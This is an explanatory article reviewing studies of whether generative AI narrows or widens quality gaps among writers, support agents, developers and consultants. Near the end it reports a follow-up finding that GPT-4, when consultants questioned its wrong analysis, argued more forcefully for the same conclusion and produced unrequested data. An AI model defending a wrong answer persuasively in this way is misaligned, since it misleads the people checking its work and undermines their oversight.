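# Does generative AI narrow or widen differences in the quality of work inside organisations?

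## What it means for AI to change the spread of quality at work

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of material to produce text, code, images or other content on request. The most important kind for office work is the large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's ChatGPT made such a model available to the public in November 2022, and employers soon gave similar tools to people who answer customers, write reports, analyse data or write software.

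Much of the research since then has measured how much faster or better people work, on average, with the tool than without it. But an average can rise because weak performers catch up, because strong performers pull further ahead, or because most people improve while a few produce worse work than before. To tell these cases apart, we need to know who gains most from the tool, how the gap between strong and weak performers changes, and whether less competent staff now make larger errors.

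Results so far are mixed. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials in a university course, sorts earlier findings by what the AI was doing. Weaker users tended to catch up where the AI supplied expertise they lacked or where its output was reliably good. Outcomes were worse or more unequal where users had to decide for themselves how much to rely on the AI.

### Expectations before 2023, for output and for pay

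Before generative AI, computers had mostly raised the output and pay of skilled workers. A conventional program follows explicit instructions, so it could take over work that people can write down as rules, such as bookkeeping and data entry. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) describe how demand and wages then fell in routine jobs, demand rose for people who could program, analyse data or do research, and wage inequality in the United States grew. Economists call this skill-biased technical change. It also appeared inside workplaces. Valve manufacturers that adopted information technology, for example, tended to employ more skilled labour and to require more skill of their machine operators.

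*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) mentions a historical counterexample, the loom, which replaced many skilled workers and so weakened the link between a person's skill and their productivity. There was also reason to think generative AI might not follow the pattern of computers, because it learns from examples instead of written rules. Some of those examples come from very good workers, whose habits it may pass on to others. In the first workplace studies, in 2023, weaker workers did gain most, contrary to expectation.

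The old expectation covered both output and pay, but the two need not move together. If AI lets junior analysts write reports nearly as good as their seniors' reports, their employer might pay them more, hire more of them, or decide that it needs fewer. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, list some of the factors that determine the outcome, including how much more writing customers buy once it becomes cheaper, and whether one senior manager directing ChatGPT does the job better than ten juniors editing its drafts.

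The economist Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that the best-known experiments give everybody the same task, whereas juniors and seniors in real firms do different things. At a law firm, first-year associates draft memos and partners manage clients, and AI is better at drafting memos. Experiments that give workers a tool also cannot measure firms' decisions not to employ those workers at all. Lichtinger reports, from research with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. A second paper by the pair models an opposing effect, in which AI lowers the expertise a well-paid occupation demands, so more people can enter it and their competition holds down the pay of those already there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages. The gap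 in output can therefore narrow while the gap in pay widens, and trials that measure only output cannot show how the pay gap will change.

### Quality, skill and gaps

Output quality is how good a finished piece of work is, as judged by graders, customers, tests or comparison with a correct answer. It is distinct from speed and volume. If a person writes ten reports a week instead of five, their output has doubled, but the quality of the reports may rise, fall or stay the same.

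AI can improve one measure of quality without improving another. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, the company gave a random half of 5,940 customer service agents an assistant built on its Qwen language models. Customers rated those agents more highly, but the share who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant helped agents diagnose problems and communicate but gave them no new authority to solve anything. In such a workplace, a gap between agents in ratings could close while a gap in solved problems stayed the same.

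Baseline skill is a worker's measured performance before getting AI. Researchers use it to sort people into stronger and weaker groups, and whether the stronger group gains more depends on which skill they measure. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment on learning in which AI did not widen the gap between participants with good and poor grades, or between those who knew more and less at the start, but a new gap opened between people who were good at working with AI and people who were not.

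The gap is the difference in output between stronger and weaker workers. The absolute gap is the stronger group's score minus the weaker group's, and the relative gap is the stronger group's score divided by the weaker group's. Narrowing means that the gap falls after AI is introduced, and widening means that it rises. The lower tail is the worst work an organisation produces.

A hypothetical team of ten shows how much these can differ. Eight people produce work that scores 4 out of 10, and the other two produce work that scores 8. Their employer then gives all ten an AI tool, which could lead to three outcomes.

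| | The eight | The two | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Team mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.8 | 4 |
| (a) | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 6 |
| (b) | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 5 |
| (c) | seven at 6, one at 1 | 9 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1 |

In (a) everyone improves, the weaker eight improve more, and both gaps narrow. In (b) everyone also improves, but the absolute gap widens from 4 to 4.5 because the stronger pair gain more points (1.5 against 1). The relative gap narrows from 2 to 1.9 because the weaker eight gain more in percentage terms (25% against about 19%). A report on this team could therefore accurately describe the gap in (b) as wider or narrower, depending on the measure used.

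Case (c) is the same as (a) except that one of the eight now hands in work that scores 1, perhaps because they passed on an AI answer that was badly wrong. The mean still rises from 4.8 to 6.1, and both gaps still narrow if the eight are represented by their average score, but the lowest score falls from 4 to 1. That drop hardly matters for a team that drafts slogans and throws the weak ones away, but it could outweigh everything else in the table for a team that calculates drug doses.

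Another weakness of relative gaps is that they depend on where the scale starts. Adding 5 points to every score in (b) doesn't change the quality of the work, but the relative gap now goes from 1.44 to 1.45, a slight widening. Division makes sense for the number of customer problems solved per hour, where zero means none, but less sense for grades from 1 to 7. Researchers who work with grades therefore often report absolute gaps in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

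### Offering a tool and using it

Many workers who have access to an AI tool don't use it. At Alibaba, 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant's suggestions, and 6.2% used them in every chat. Researchers can therefore estimate two effects. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The effect of use is how much the tool changed outcomes for those who used it.

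Directly comparing users with non-users would mislead, because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. Ni and colleagues avoided this problem by using the random assignment of access. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 0.228. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimated effect of 0.184 points for moving from no use to use in every chat, among agents whose use rose because they had access. This calculation is valid only if access has no effect on agents who ignore the tool. Ni and colleagues found no detectable change in the work of agents who never used it.

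The distinction matters for the gap between strong and weak workers because they may use a tool at different rates. Agents whose earlier ratings were in the bottom fifth used the suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for those in the top fifth. A tool that helped both groups equally each time they used it would still have narrowed the gap between them.

Some people in control groups find an AI tool on their own, which makes the effect of access look smaller than it would against a group with no AI at all. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in Argentina in late 2025 with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They estimate that 84% of the people with access used it, and that 13% of the people without access used some AI anyway. Their main result is the effect of access.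 Employers need to know this effect when deciding whether to buy a tool, because they can provide one more easily than they can make people use it well.

### Three measurement traps

The most common trap is regression to the mean. Any single score mixes skill with luck. If a researcher picks out the people with the lowest scores, that group will contain more than its share of people who had a bad day, and on the next test they will do better on average even without help. The highest scorers will do worse on average for the same reason. In a study of AI at work, this looks exactly like a narrowing gap. Francis Galton described the pattern more than a century ago, after finding that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that it is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme when there is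 no equivalent comparison group.

An experiment by Noy and Zhang shows roughly how much a study without a control group could overstate ChatGPT's effect on differences in quality. In early 2023 they asked 453 professionals to complete two writing tasks each, and offered half of them ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) for the second. Three evaluators graded each piece from 1 to 7, and their grades for the same piece had a correlation of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among people not offered ChatGPT, the correlation between first and second grades was 0.41, so someone who scored one standard deviation below average on the first task would tend to score only about 0.4 below on the second, unaided. Among those offered ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. The tool's effect is the drop from 0.41 to 0.14, but without a control group the whole drop from 1 to 0.14 would have been attributed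 to it.

The amount of narrowing at Alibaba is also less certain than the published figures suggest. Among agents with the assistant, the average rating of the lowest fifth rose from 2.184 to 2.981, and that of the top fifth fell from 4.008 to 3.846. But Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings in the preceding four weeks, when each had about 38 rated chats on average. Individual ratings vary so much that chance alone would typically move an average of 38 by about 0.3 points. Bad luck would therefore put some agents in the lowest fifth and good luck would put others in the top fifth, and their ratings would tend to move back toward the average even without AI. Ni and colleagues estimate that access raised ratings in the lowest fifth by 0.812 points, which attributes the whole rise to the assistant. Their regression table lists adjustments for each agent and each day, but none for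 how the ratings of each fifth changed among agents without the assistant. Without that adjustment, the estimate would count the movement back toward the average as an effect of AI. The average effect across all agents does not have this problem.

Grading scales can also mislead when they leave the best people no room to score higher. In case (b), the absolute gap widened from 4 to 4.5, but suppose the graders' scale had stopped at 8. The two strong people would have scored 8 both before and after, the other eight people would have gone from 4 to 5, and the gap would have seemed to narrow from 4 to 3. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, which used a seven-point scale, people with high first grades kept their grade level when they had ChatGPT and finished about ten minutes sooner. We cannot tell from the grades whether their work also improved in ways the scale could not register.

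A task that is too hard has the opposite flaw, because everyone without AI fails and there is no gap for the tool to change. Cruces and colleagues piloted their business problem to avoid both flaws, making it hard for less educated participants but possible without help. Scores among people with the assistant remained spread out instead of bunching at the maximum.

The third mistake is to treat the staff of one selective firm as representative of the whole population. Employers hire people who resemble each other in ability and training, so "weak" in a study of one firm means weak among the people it hired. AI might narrow differences within that group without narrowing those between the group and everyone else. Haslberger and colleagues found a similar pattern in July 2023, when they gave three text tasks to 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom and encouraged about half to use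 ChatGPT. Differences in performance shrank within occupations in most cases, but not between occupations or levels of education, and younger people gained more than older ones.

Cruces and colleagues observe that education made no difference to unassisted performance in the British study, so there was no educational gap for ChatGPT to close. On their own task, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher without AI. A study of the wider population, like a study of one firm, can therefore miss AI's effect on a gap if the gap does not appear on its tasks.

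### The very best workers

Most studies group workers into halves or fifths, so they show little about the few outstanding workers. In the invented team, the top fifth is two people who both score 8. If they had scored 7 and 9 instead, their average would still be 8. If AI then moved both scores to 8.5, the average of the top fifth would rise from 8 to 8.5, but the team's best score would fall from 9 to 8.5.

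Even a large sample includes few of the very best workers. The top fifth of Alibaba's 5,940 agents is nearly 1,200 people, but the top 1% would be about 60, roughly half of them with the assistant. In a group that small, chance can easily hide a modest effect. The agents in the top fifth were also beginners, since everyone in the experiment had been in the job for less than a year, and for about four months on average.

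The omission matters because a small number of people can do much of an organisation's good work. In One Useful Thing's *everyone is above average*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that the difference between top and bottom performers is profound among programmers, middle managers and radiologists, and that finding and keeping the top ones has tremendous benefits. A comparison of the upper and lower halves of a workforce may barely show whether AI makes these few people much better or slightly worse.

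## 2023: the first workplace studies, where weaker workers gained most

The view that generative AI helps weaker workers most is based largely on three early studies, of professional writing, customer support and software development. In all three, people with less skill or experience gained more on average, though the evidence is much weaker for developers than for the others.

The support staff in these studies had an assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020; the writers had ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5; and the developers had the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Today's models are far more capable, so the numbers below do not describe them. People still cite the numbers. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026), for example, retells the customer-support result without giving its date or naming the model.

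### Writing with ChatGPT

Noy and Zhang's experiment of early 2023 had 453 participants, all college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources professionals or managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good grades. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing which writers had ChatGPT.

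Between the two tasks, half the participants signed up for ChatGPT and the other half for an unrelated editing program, so that both groups had the same interruption. About 80% of those offered ChatGPT used it on the second task. The group with access took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the other group, and its grades were about 0.45 standard deviations higher (0.41 in a chart in the same article). These figures measure the effect of having access to ChatGPT. The effect of using it was probably larger, since 10% to 20% of the other group used it anyway.

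With ChatGPT, people who had low grades on the first task gained one to two points, while those with high grades stayed level. The gap in quality narrowed, but the gap in speed hardly changed because both groups saved about ten minutes. The correlation between first and second grades fell from 0.41 to 0.14. This drop of 0.27 is too large to put down to chance, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.41.

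There is no sign that the weaker writers had learned to write better. A third of the people with access reported handing in ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Another 53% reported editing it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. People who edited longer did not get higher grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no better on average than raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang gave to the same kind of grader. The finished work became more alike because nearly everyone handed in text by the same program, which mostly removed the differences in their own writing.

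### Customer support with a GPT-3 assistant

The study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues first appeared in April 2023 and was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It covers technical support staff for a large American company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small businesses in the United States. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and staff spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The AI assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to the company's internal documentation. Staff could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

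The data cover 5,172 people and 3 million chats. Only 1,636 of those people ever had access to the assistant, though Leigh writes that more than 5,000 did. Most of the 1,636 started using it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions, so people on the same team started in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout as a substitute for random assignment. They compared the change in each person's output after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among people who did not have it.

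Comparing changes in output matters because managers chose who got the assistant first. Workers who eventually got it were solving 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The company ran a small randomised pilot in August 2020, but it adds little evidence because the researchers could not identify its control group.

The assistant raised output by 0.30 problems an hour, or about 15%. Four other standard analyses of the same rollout give estimates from 0.22 to 0.58, or roughly 11% to 29%. (The figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices that some articles quote come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper.) Almost all of the gain was in speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and staff handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from no change, and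 customer satisfaction stayed the same.

Less skilled and less experienced staff solved about 30% more problems an hour with the assistant. The study measured skill as a person's rank within their company on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, averaged over three months, and experience as months in the job when the assistant was introduced.

| Skill before the assistant | Extra problems solved per hour | Time in the job | Extra problems solved per hour |
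|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The absolute gap between the highest and lowest fifths shrank by about half a problem an hour, and the relative gap shrank too. Nearly all of the narrowing came from those two groups. The middle three fifths gained similar amounts, so the absolute gaps between them barely changed.

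Among the top fifth of staff, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI's suggestions may have distracted the best staff, or that these staff may have found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one. The best staff also followed the suggestions more often over time, and this increase was as fast as everyone else's. This may be over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that the worker should have rejected or corrected. Ni and colleagues also found signs in the Alibaba trial that an assistant can disrupt how top performers work.

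Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern, including the decline at the top, because the researchers ranked people on some of the same measures they then checked for changes. To test this, they plotted the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time. Output rose in all three after the assistant was introduced, whereas regression alone would have lowered it in the top third. Regression therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it could still have slightly reduced the top third's measured gain.

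Sorting people by time in the job avoids this problem, because length of service is not a noisy score. The results look similar, including a small fall in quality among people with more than a year's experience. But newcomers improve quickly even without AI, and the published table lists no adjustment for that in these estimates, so some of the 0.71 is probably ordinary learning.

### Newcomers who caught up, and what happened when the tool failed

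Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared people who had been employed for the same length of time, to separate the assistant's effect from ordinary learning. New staff initially resolved about 1.8 problems an hour with or without the assistant. Those who never had it took eight to ten months to reach about 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months and passed 3 after five. On several measures, people with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as people with more than six months' experience without it.

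Turnover was so high that the company regarded anyone who had been there more than six months as very experienced. Turnover also complicates the comparison, because the averages at each month include only people who had not left, and the assistant appears to have made newcomers less likely to leave. A third group provides more convincing evidence. These workers improved at the usual rate for their first four months without the assistant, then faster once they got it in the fifth.

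Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages to test whether newcomers had learned from the assistant or only relied on it. The assistant occasionally stopped working for minutes or hours, leaving staff to work without it. The company recorded solved problems only by month, so the researchers looked at the length of chats during these outages. People who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were faster. The improvement appeared among people who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

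This is evidence of learning, but it is weaker than the main result. Outages were rare, and the estimates vary widely, from no reduction in chat length in one period to more than eight minutes in the next. The staff who followed the assistant most closely had also shortened their chats by about three minutes before they had it, so part of the later improvement may have happened anyway. Shorter chats are not necessarily better, and the outages cannot show whether staff solved as many problems without the tool.

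### Software developers with Copilot

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that three companies ran between September 2022 and December 2023. Microsoft and Accenture gave Copilot to a random group of developers and made the rest wait. An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to everyone over about six weeks, in random order. After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained.

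The main measure was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which others review before it is merged. Using Copilot raised the number by 26% across the three companies, with a plausible range from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off many of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative but extremely imprecise, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21%.

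These figures measure the effect of using the tool. The effect of being offered access was much smaller, at 4.7% for Microsoft and Accenture together, and Cui and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. Many developers did not take up the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share rose above 40% only after reminder emails several months later.

The evidence that juniors gained more comes from Microsoft alone, because only Microsoft supplied details about its developers. On three measures of output, newer developers increased their work by 27% to 39%, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving colleagues. The increases were 21% to 40% for developers in junior positions and 7% to 16% for those in senior ones. None of these differences is statistically significant in the main estimates. The effect of being given access to Copilot did differ significantly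 between the groups, but newer and more junior developers were also more likely to adopt it, so the difference could reflect who used Copilot as well as how much it helped them.

Tenure and job level are stand-ins for skill. When Cui and colleagues split developers by baseline output instead, the less productive half completed 33% more pull requests and the more productive half 24% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real and the relative gap narrowed, the absolute gap may have widened, because the more productive half started from a higher output.

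Pull requests also measure volume more than quality. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of proposed changes after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, the success rate for builds, which turn code into a working program, fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues tentatively conclude that the effect on quality may differ between companies.

### How AI might pass on the habits of the best workers

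To explain the narrowing in customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that good support staff know things that are hard to write down as rules, such as how to calm an angry customer. The best of them ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A manager with little time may tell a slow worker to be quicker without explaining how.

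The assistant's developer trained it on past chats and records of how long they took and whether they solved the problem, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The model learned which replies tend to go with quick, successful outcomes, without anyone having to spell out what makes them good. It then suggested similar replies to all workers during their chats. A weaker worker might see a question they would not have thought to ask, while a top performer would see something close to what they were about to type. In Stanford HAI's *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023), Brynjolfsson says the best may gain less "precisely because AI recommendations capture the knowledge embodied in their own behaviors".

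If this is right, weaker staff should start to write more like stronger staff, and they did. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the chats of the top and bottom fifths of staff was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. That is a sizeable change, since a top performer's own chats from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. Weaker staff accounted for most of the change, though some of it may reflect changes in what customers asked about.

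People who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. But workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Chats became 14% shorter on the subjects each worker had handled least and 10% shorter on those they had handled most, which fits the idea that the assistant supplies experience a worker lacks.

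An assistant that learns this way keeps needing new good examples. If top performers accept its suggestions instead of working out their own replies, later versions will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline during the study, since people who started with later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who started with earlier ones. They suggest that employers may need to pay their best staff for the examples they provide.

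The study cannot show that the examples from top performers made the difference, because no staff used an assistant trained without the extra weight on those chats. The other two studies also suggest that a tool can help weaker workers without being trained on the work of their best colleagues. ChatGPT had not been trained on the work of the best writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment, and Copilot was trained on public code. A simpler explanation, which would cover both ChatGPT and the support assistant, is that the tool offers work of a certain standard and people who would otherwise fall below it gain most. Training on top performers' work is one way to raise that standard.

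### Other explanations

An upper limit on scores does not explain the customer-support result, because problems solved per hour has no fixed maximum. The share of problems solved does have one, but the best staff's share fell. A limit is more plausible for Noy and Zhang's seven-point grades, but the average with ChatGPT was only 4.5, so most participants had room to do better. The gap in grades more likely narrowed because participants handed in similar work.

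Help with English may also explain some of the gain, since 89% of the support staff worked outside the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model rate how much each person's messages read like a native speaker's, on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant raised the ratings by 0.25 points in the Philippines and 0.16 in the United States. But better English is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because ratings were already about 4.6 before staff had the assistant, and better English alone would not explain why people gained most on subjects they rarely dealt with.

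Better search might explain that last result just as well. The assistant supplied links to technical documents, which would be most useful to people who did not already know the answer. Those documents contain the company's knowledge rather than the habits of its best staff. The study does not separate the effect of the links from the effect of the suggested replies.

The tasks may also have suited AI unusually well. Support staff dealt with a fairly stable product, and the assistant made no suggestion when it had too few past examples. But the problems staff handled were often complex, and the time savings were smallest on the most routine subjects, so easy questions alone cannot explain the gains.

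The objection applies more strongly to the writing experiment. A short set of instructions contained everything ChatGPT needed, and the tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose. In real jobs, much of the necessary information is not in the instructions. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them there, mostly because it lacked enough information about their customers or products.

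The tasks also did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered requiring them but decided this would make the tasks artificial or too costly to fact-check. A participant who passed on an invented figure might therefore have received a good grade. Weaker writers produced better prose with ChatGPT, but the experiment cannot show whether they also made more serious mistakes. An experiment with consultants later in 2023 included a task with a correct answer, and those who used AI got it wrong more often.

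## 2023: the consultant experiment, with better work on some tasks and more wrong answers on another

In May and June 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Consultants who had GPT-4 did better work on one set of tasks and gave more wrong answers on another. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) released the results that September in a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The journal *Organization Science* published a revised version in March 2026. Some grades changed between the two versions, so there are two sets of published numbers.

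Each consultant first did a task without AI to measure their baseline skill. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write instructions for it. About half of the consultants (385) planned the launch of a new product, and the other 373 worked on a business problem with a correct answer. Of those offered GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of having access to it is almost the same as the effect of using it. Taking part counted towards annual bonuses, and supervisors were told who had come in the top fifth.

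The researchers tested the tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and chose one set on each side of its capability frontier, the boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. They call this frontier jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. For example, some models of the time were good at inventing product ideas but made mistakes in basic arithmetic. Consultants working to a deadline usually haven't run such tests, and the frontier changes with each new model.

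| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product launch** | | | |
| Average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Standard deviation of quality | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| **Business problem** | | | |
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average coherence (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Average minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

### Better work on the product launch

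The product task had 18 questions and lasted 90 minutes. Consultants proposed ideas for a new shoe, picked one, divided the market into segments, planned the launch and wrote a press release. Three business students graded each answer. Access to GPT-4 raised average quality by 30%, and access with the overview raised it by 34%. A randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 but no overview outscored a randomly chosen one without AI about 93% of the time.

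Product and industrial design students with footwear experience later regraded the answers and found slightly larger gains. The gain was much smaller, at 12% to 14%, when design students rated the shoe ideas one at a time for creativity alone. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from how whole answers were presented. Consultants with GPT-4 also produced ideas that were 41% less diverse, according to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment.

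### What the gains of the two halves measure

The working paper reports that GPT-4 improved the work of the lower half of consultants by 43% and that of the upper half by 17%. Harvard Business School's AI Institute summarises the published article in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which gives 31% and 11%. For both pairs of figures, the researchers split the consultants who had GPT-4 by their grades on a baseline task done without AI, then compared each half's grades on the main task with its baseline grades. Between the two versions, the number of graders per answer rose from two to three, and the average grade without AI rose from 4.10 to 4.38.

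Neither pair of figures shows how much AI helped each half, because neither includes the consultants who worked without it. In the published figures, the two halves together improved on their own baseline by roughly 20%, while consultants with GPT-4 scored 32% higher than those without. Random assignment should have given all the groups similar baselines, so consultants without AI must have scored about a tenth lower on the main task than on the baseline task, which consisted of only five questions about a new drink.

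Regression to the mean also exaggerates the contrast between the two halves, because a single half-hour task determined which half each consultant was in. Across all 385 consultants, each extra point on the baseline task predicted only 0.17 extra points on the main task. This link may be weak because GPT-4, which two-thirds of the consultants had, evened out the quality of their work, or because the baseline task measured skill poorly. The change in each half's scores among consultants without AI would distinguish between these explanations, but the published tables do not give it.

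The lower half probably gained more, so the absolute gap probably narrowed, but the experiment does not establish by how much. The 11% for the upper half is probably too low an estimate of AI's effect on them. Without AI, their scores would have tended to fall below their baseline, because scores on the main task were generally lower and because of regression to the mean. The best customer support staff, by contrast, gained almost nothing.

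### Why the spread did not shrink

The consultants' grades varied more with GPT-4 than without it, which suggests that it did not bring everyone to the same level. The standard deviation rose from 0.45 without AI to 0.61 with GPT-4 alone and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. The increase with GPT-4 alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one could be.

This is compatible with a narrower gap between the two halves. The gap reflects only differences related to baseline skill, while the standard deviation covers all differences in the finished work. GPT-4 could have removed much of the advantage of people who were good at the task unaided, while creating new differences between people who used it well and people who used it badly. The people who used it best may not have been the ones who did best without it.

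Consultants differed in how much of GPT-4's text they kept. Most kept nearly all of it, and in the working paper those who kept more got higher scores. But GPT-4 itself almost certainly gave those scores, and it may give higher grades to its own prose. The scores in that analysis start at about 7.5, while the human graders' averages for consultants with GPT-4 were below 6.

Candelon and colleagues nevertheless write that the variance in performance was "dramatically reduced". They also relied on GPT-4's grades, and they compared the baseline task with the main task. An average over 18 answers varies less by chance than an average over five, so the spread would probably have shrunk without any AI. GPT-4 also graded generously, giving AI-assisted work about 8.4 out of 10 on average, which left little room for the best answers to stand out. The human grades in the table show no reduction in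 variance. They cover different groups doing the same task, so they avoid the problem of unequal averages and largely avoid that of generous grading.

The wider spread was harmless for an employer in this case, because nearly all the work done with GPT-4 was better than typical work done without it. On the business problem, however, wrong answers became more common with GPT-4.

### More wrong answers on the business problem

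The second task concerned Kleding, a fictitious company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what it meant. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would get the answer wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions and documents.

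The share of wrong answers rose from 16% without AI to 29% with GPT-4 alone and 40% with GPT-4 and the overview. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. BCG's figure of 23% is the same fall as a proportion of the 84% who were right without AI.

The result shows what can happen when an AI model gives people a wrong answer, but not how often that happens in consulting. It comes from a single task, chosen because the model failed at it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that such a task was hard to design because GPT-4 was so capable. Later models may well solve it. Most consultants who used GPT-4 still reached the right conclusion.

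The consultants who received the overview did worst, even though it included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned against relying heavily on the tool for this kind of problem. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the overview made them overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The difference between 71% and 60% could also be due to chance, since one that large would arise nearly one time in ten if the overview had no effect.

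### Why a manager might not notice

Business students and BCG consultants also rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each memo was, without knowing which brand was the right answer. Memos written with GPT-4 scored higher, including those that recommended the wrong brand.

| Estimated coherence (1–10) | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memos | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Wrong memos | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

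These estimates come from adding the published effects of GPT-4 to the averages without it. They are imprecise for the wrong memos, since only 105 consultants got the answer wrong. Some of the people who were wrong with GPT-4 would also probably have been right without it, and they may write better memos anyway. But by these estimates, a typical wrong memo written with GPT-4 was more coherent than a typical correct memo written without it.

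A manager often has little besides the memo itself to judge a junior colleague's work by. Writing a clear argument used to take some understanding of the problem, so a muddled memo was a reason to look more closely. In this experiment, muddled writing was a weak sign of a wrong answer even without AI (6.0 against 5.3), and among consultants with GPT-4 alone, the wrong answers may have come with the clearer memos. To find the mistake, a manager would have had to read the interview notes alongside the spreadsheet, repeating much of the work. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes over the whole task, and a manager who spent even half that time on every memo would lose much of the benefit of delegating. The experiment did not include managers, so it cannot show how many of the errors they would have caught.

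Asking the AI to check itself may not help much either. A follow-up study examined what happened when the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 questioned its analysis. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that the model tended to argue more forcefully for the same conclusion instead of analysing the problem afresh. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it sometimes produced large amounts of data nobody had asked for. Hila Lifshitz, who worked on both studies, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", meaning the practice of having a person check what an AI produces. That claim goes too far for this experiment, because about two-thirds of the people with GPT-4 did not end up with its wrong answer. The findings are better evidence against checking an answer by questioning the model instead of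 going back to the documents.

### Over-reliance, and an earlier experiment with recruiters

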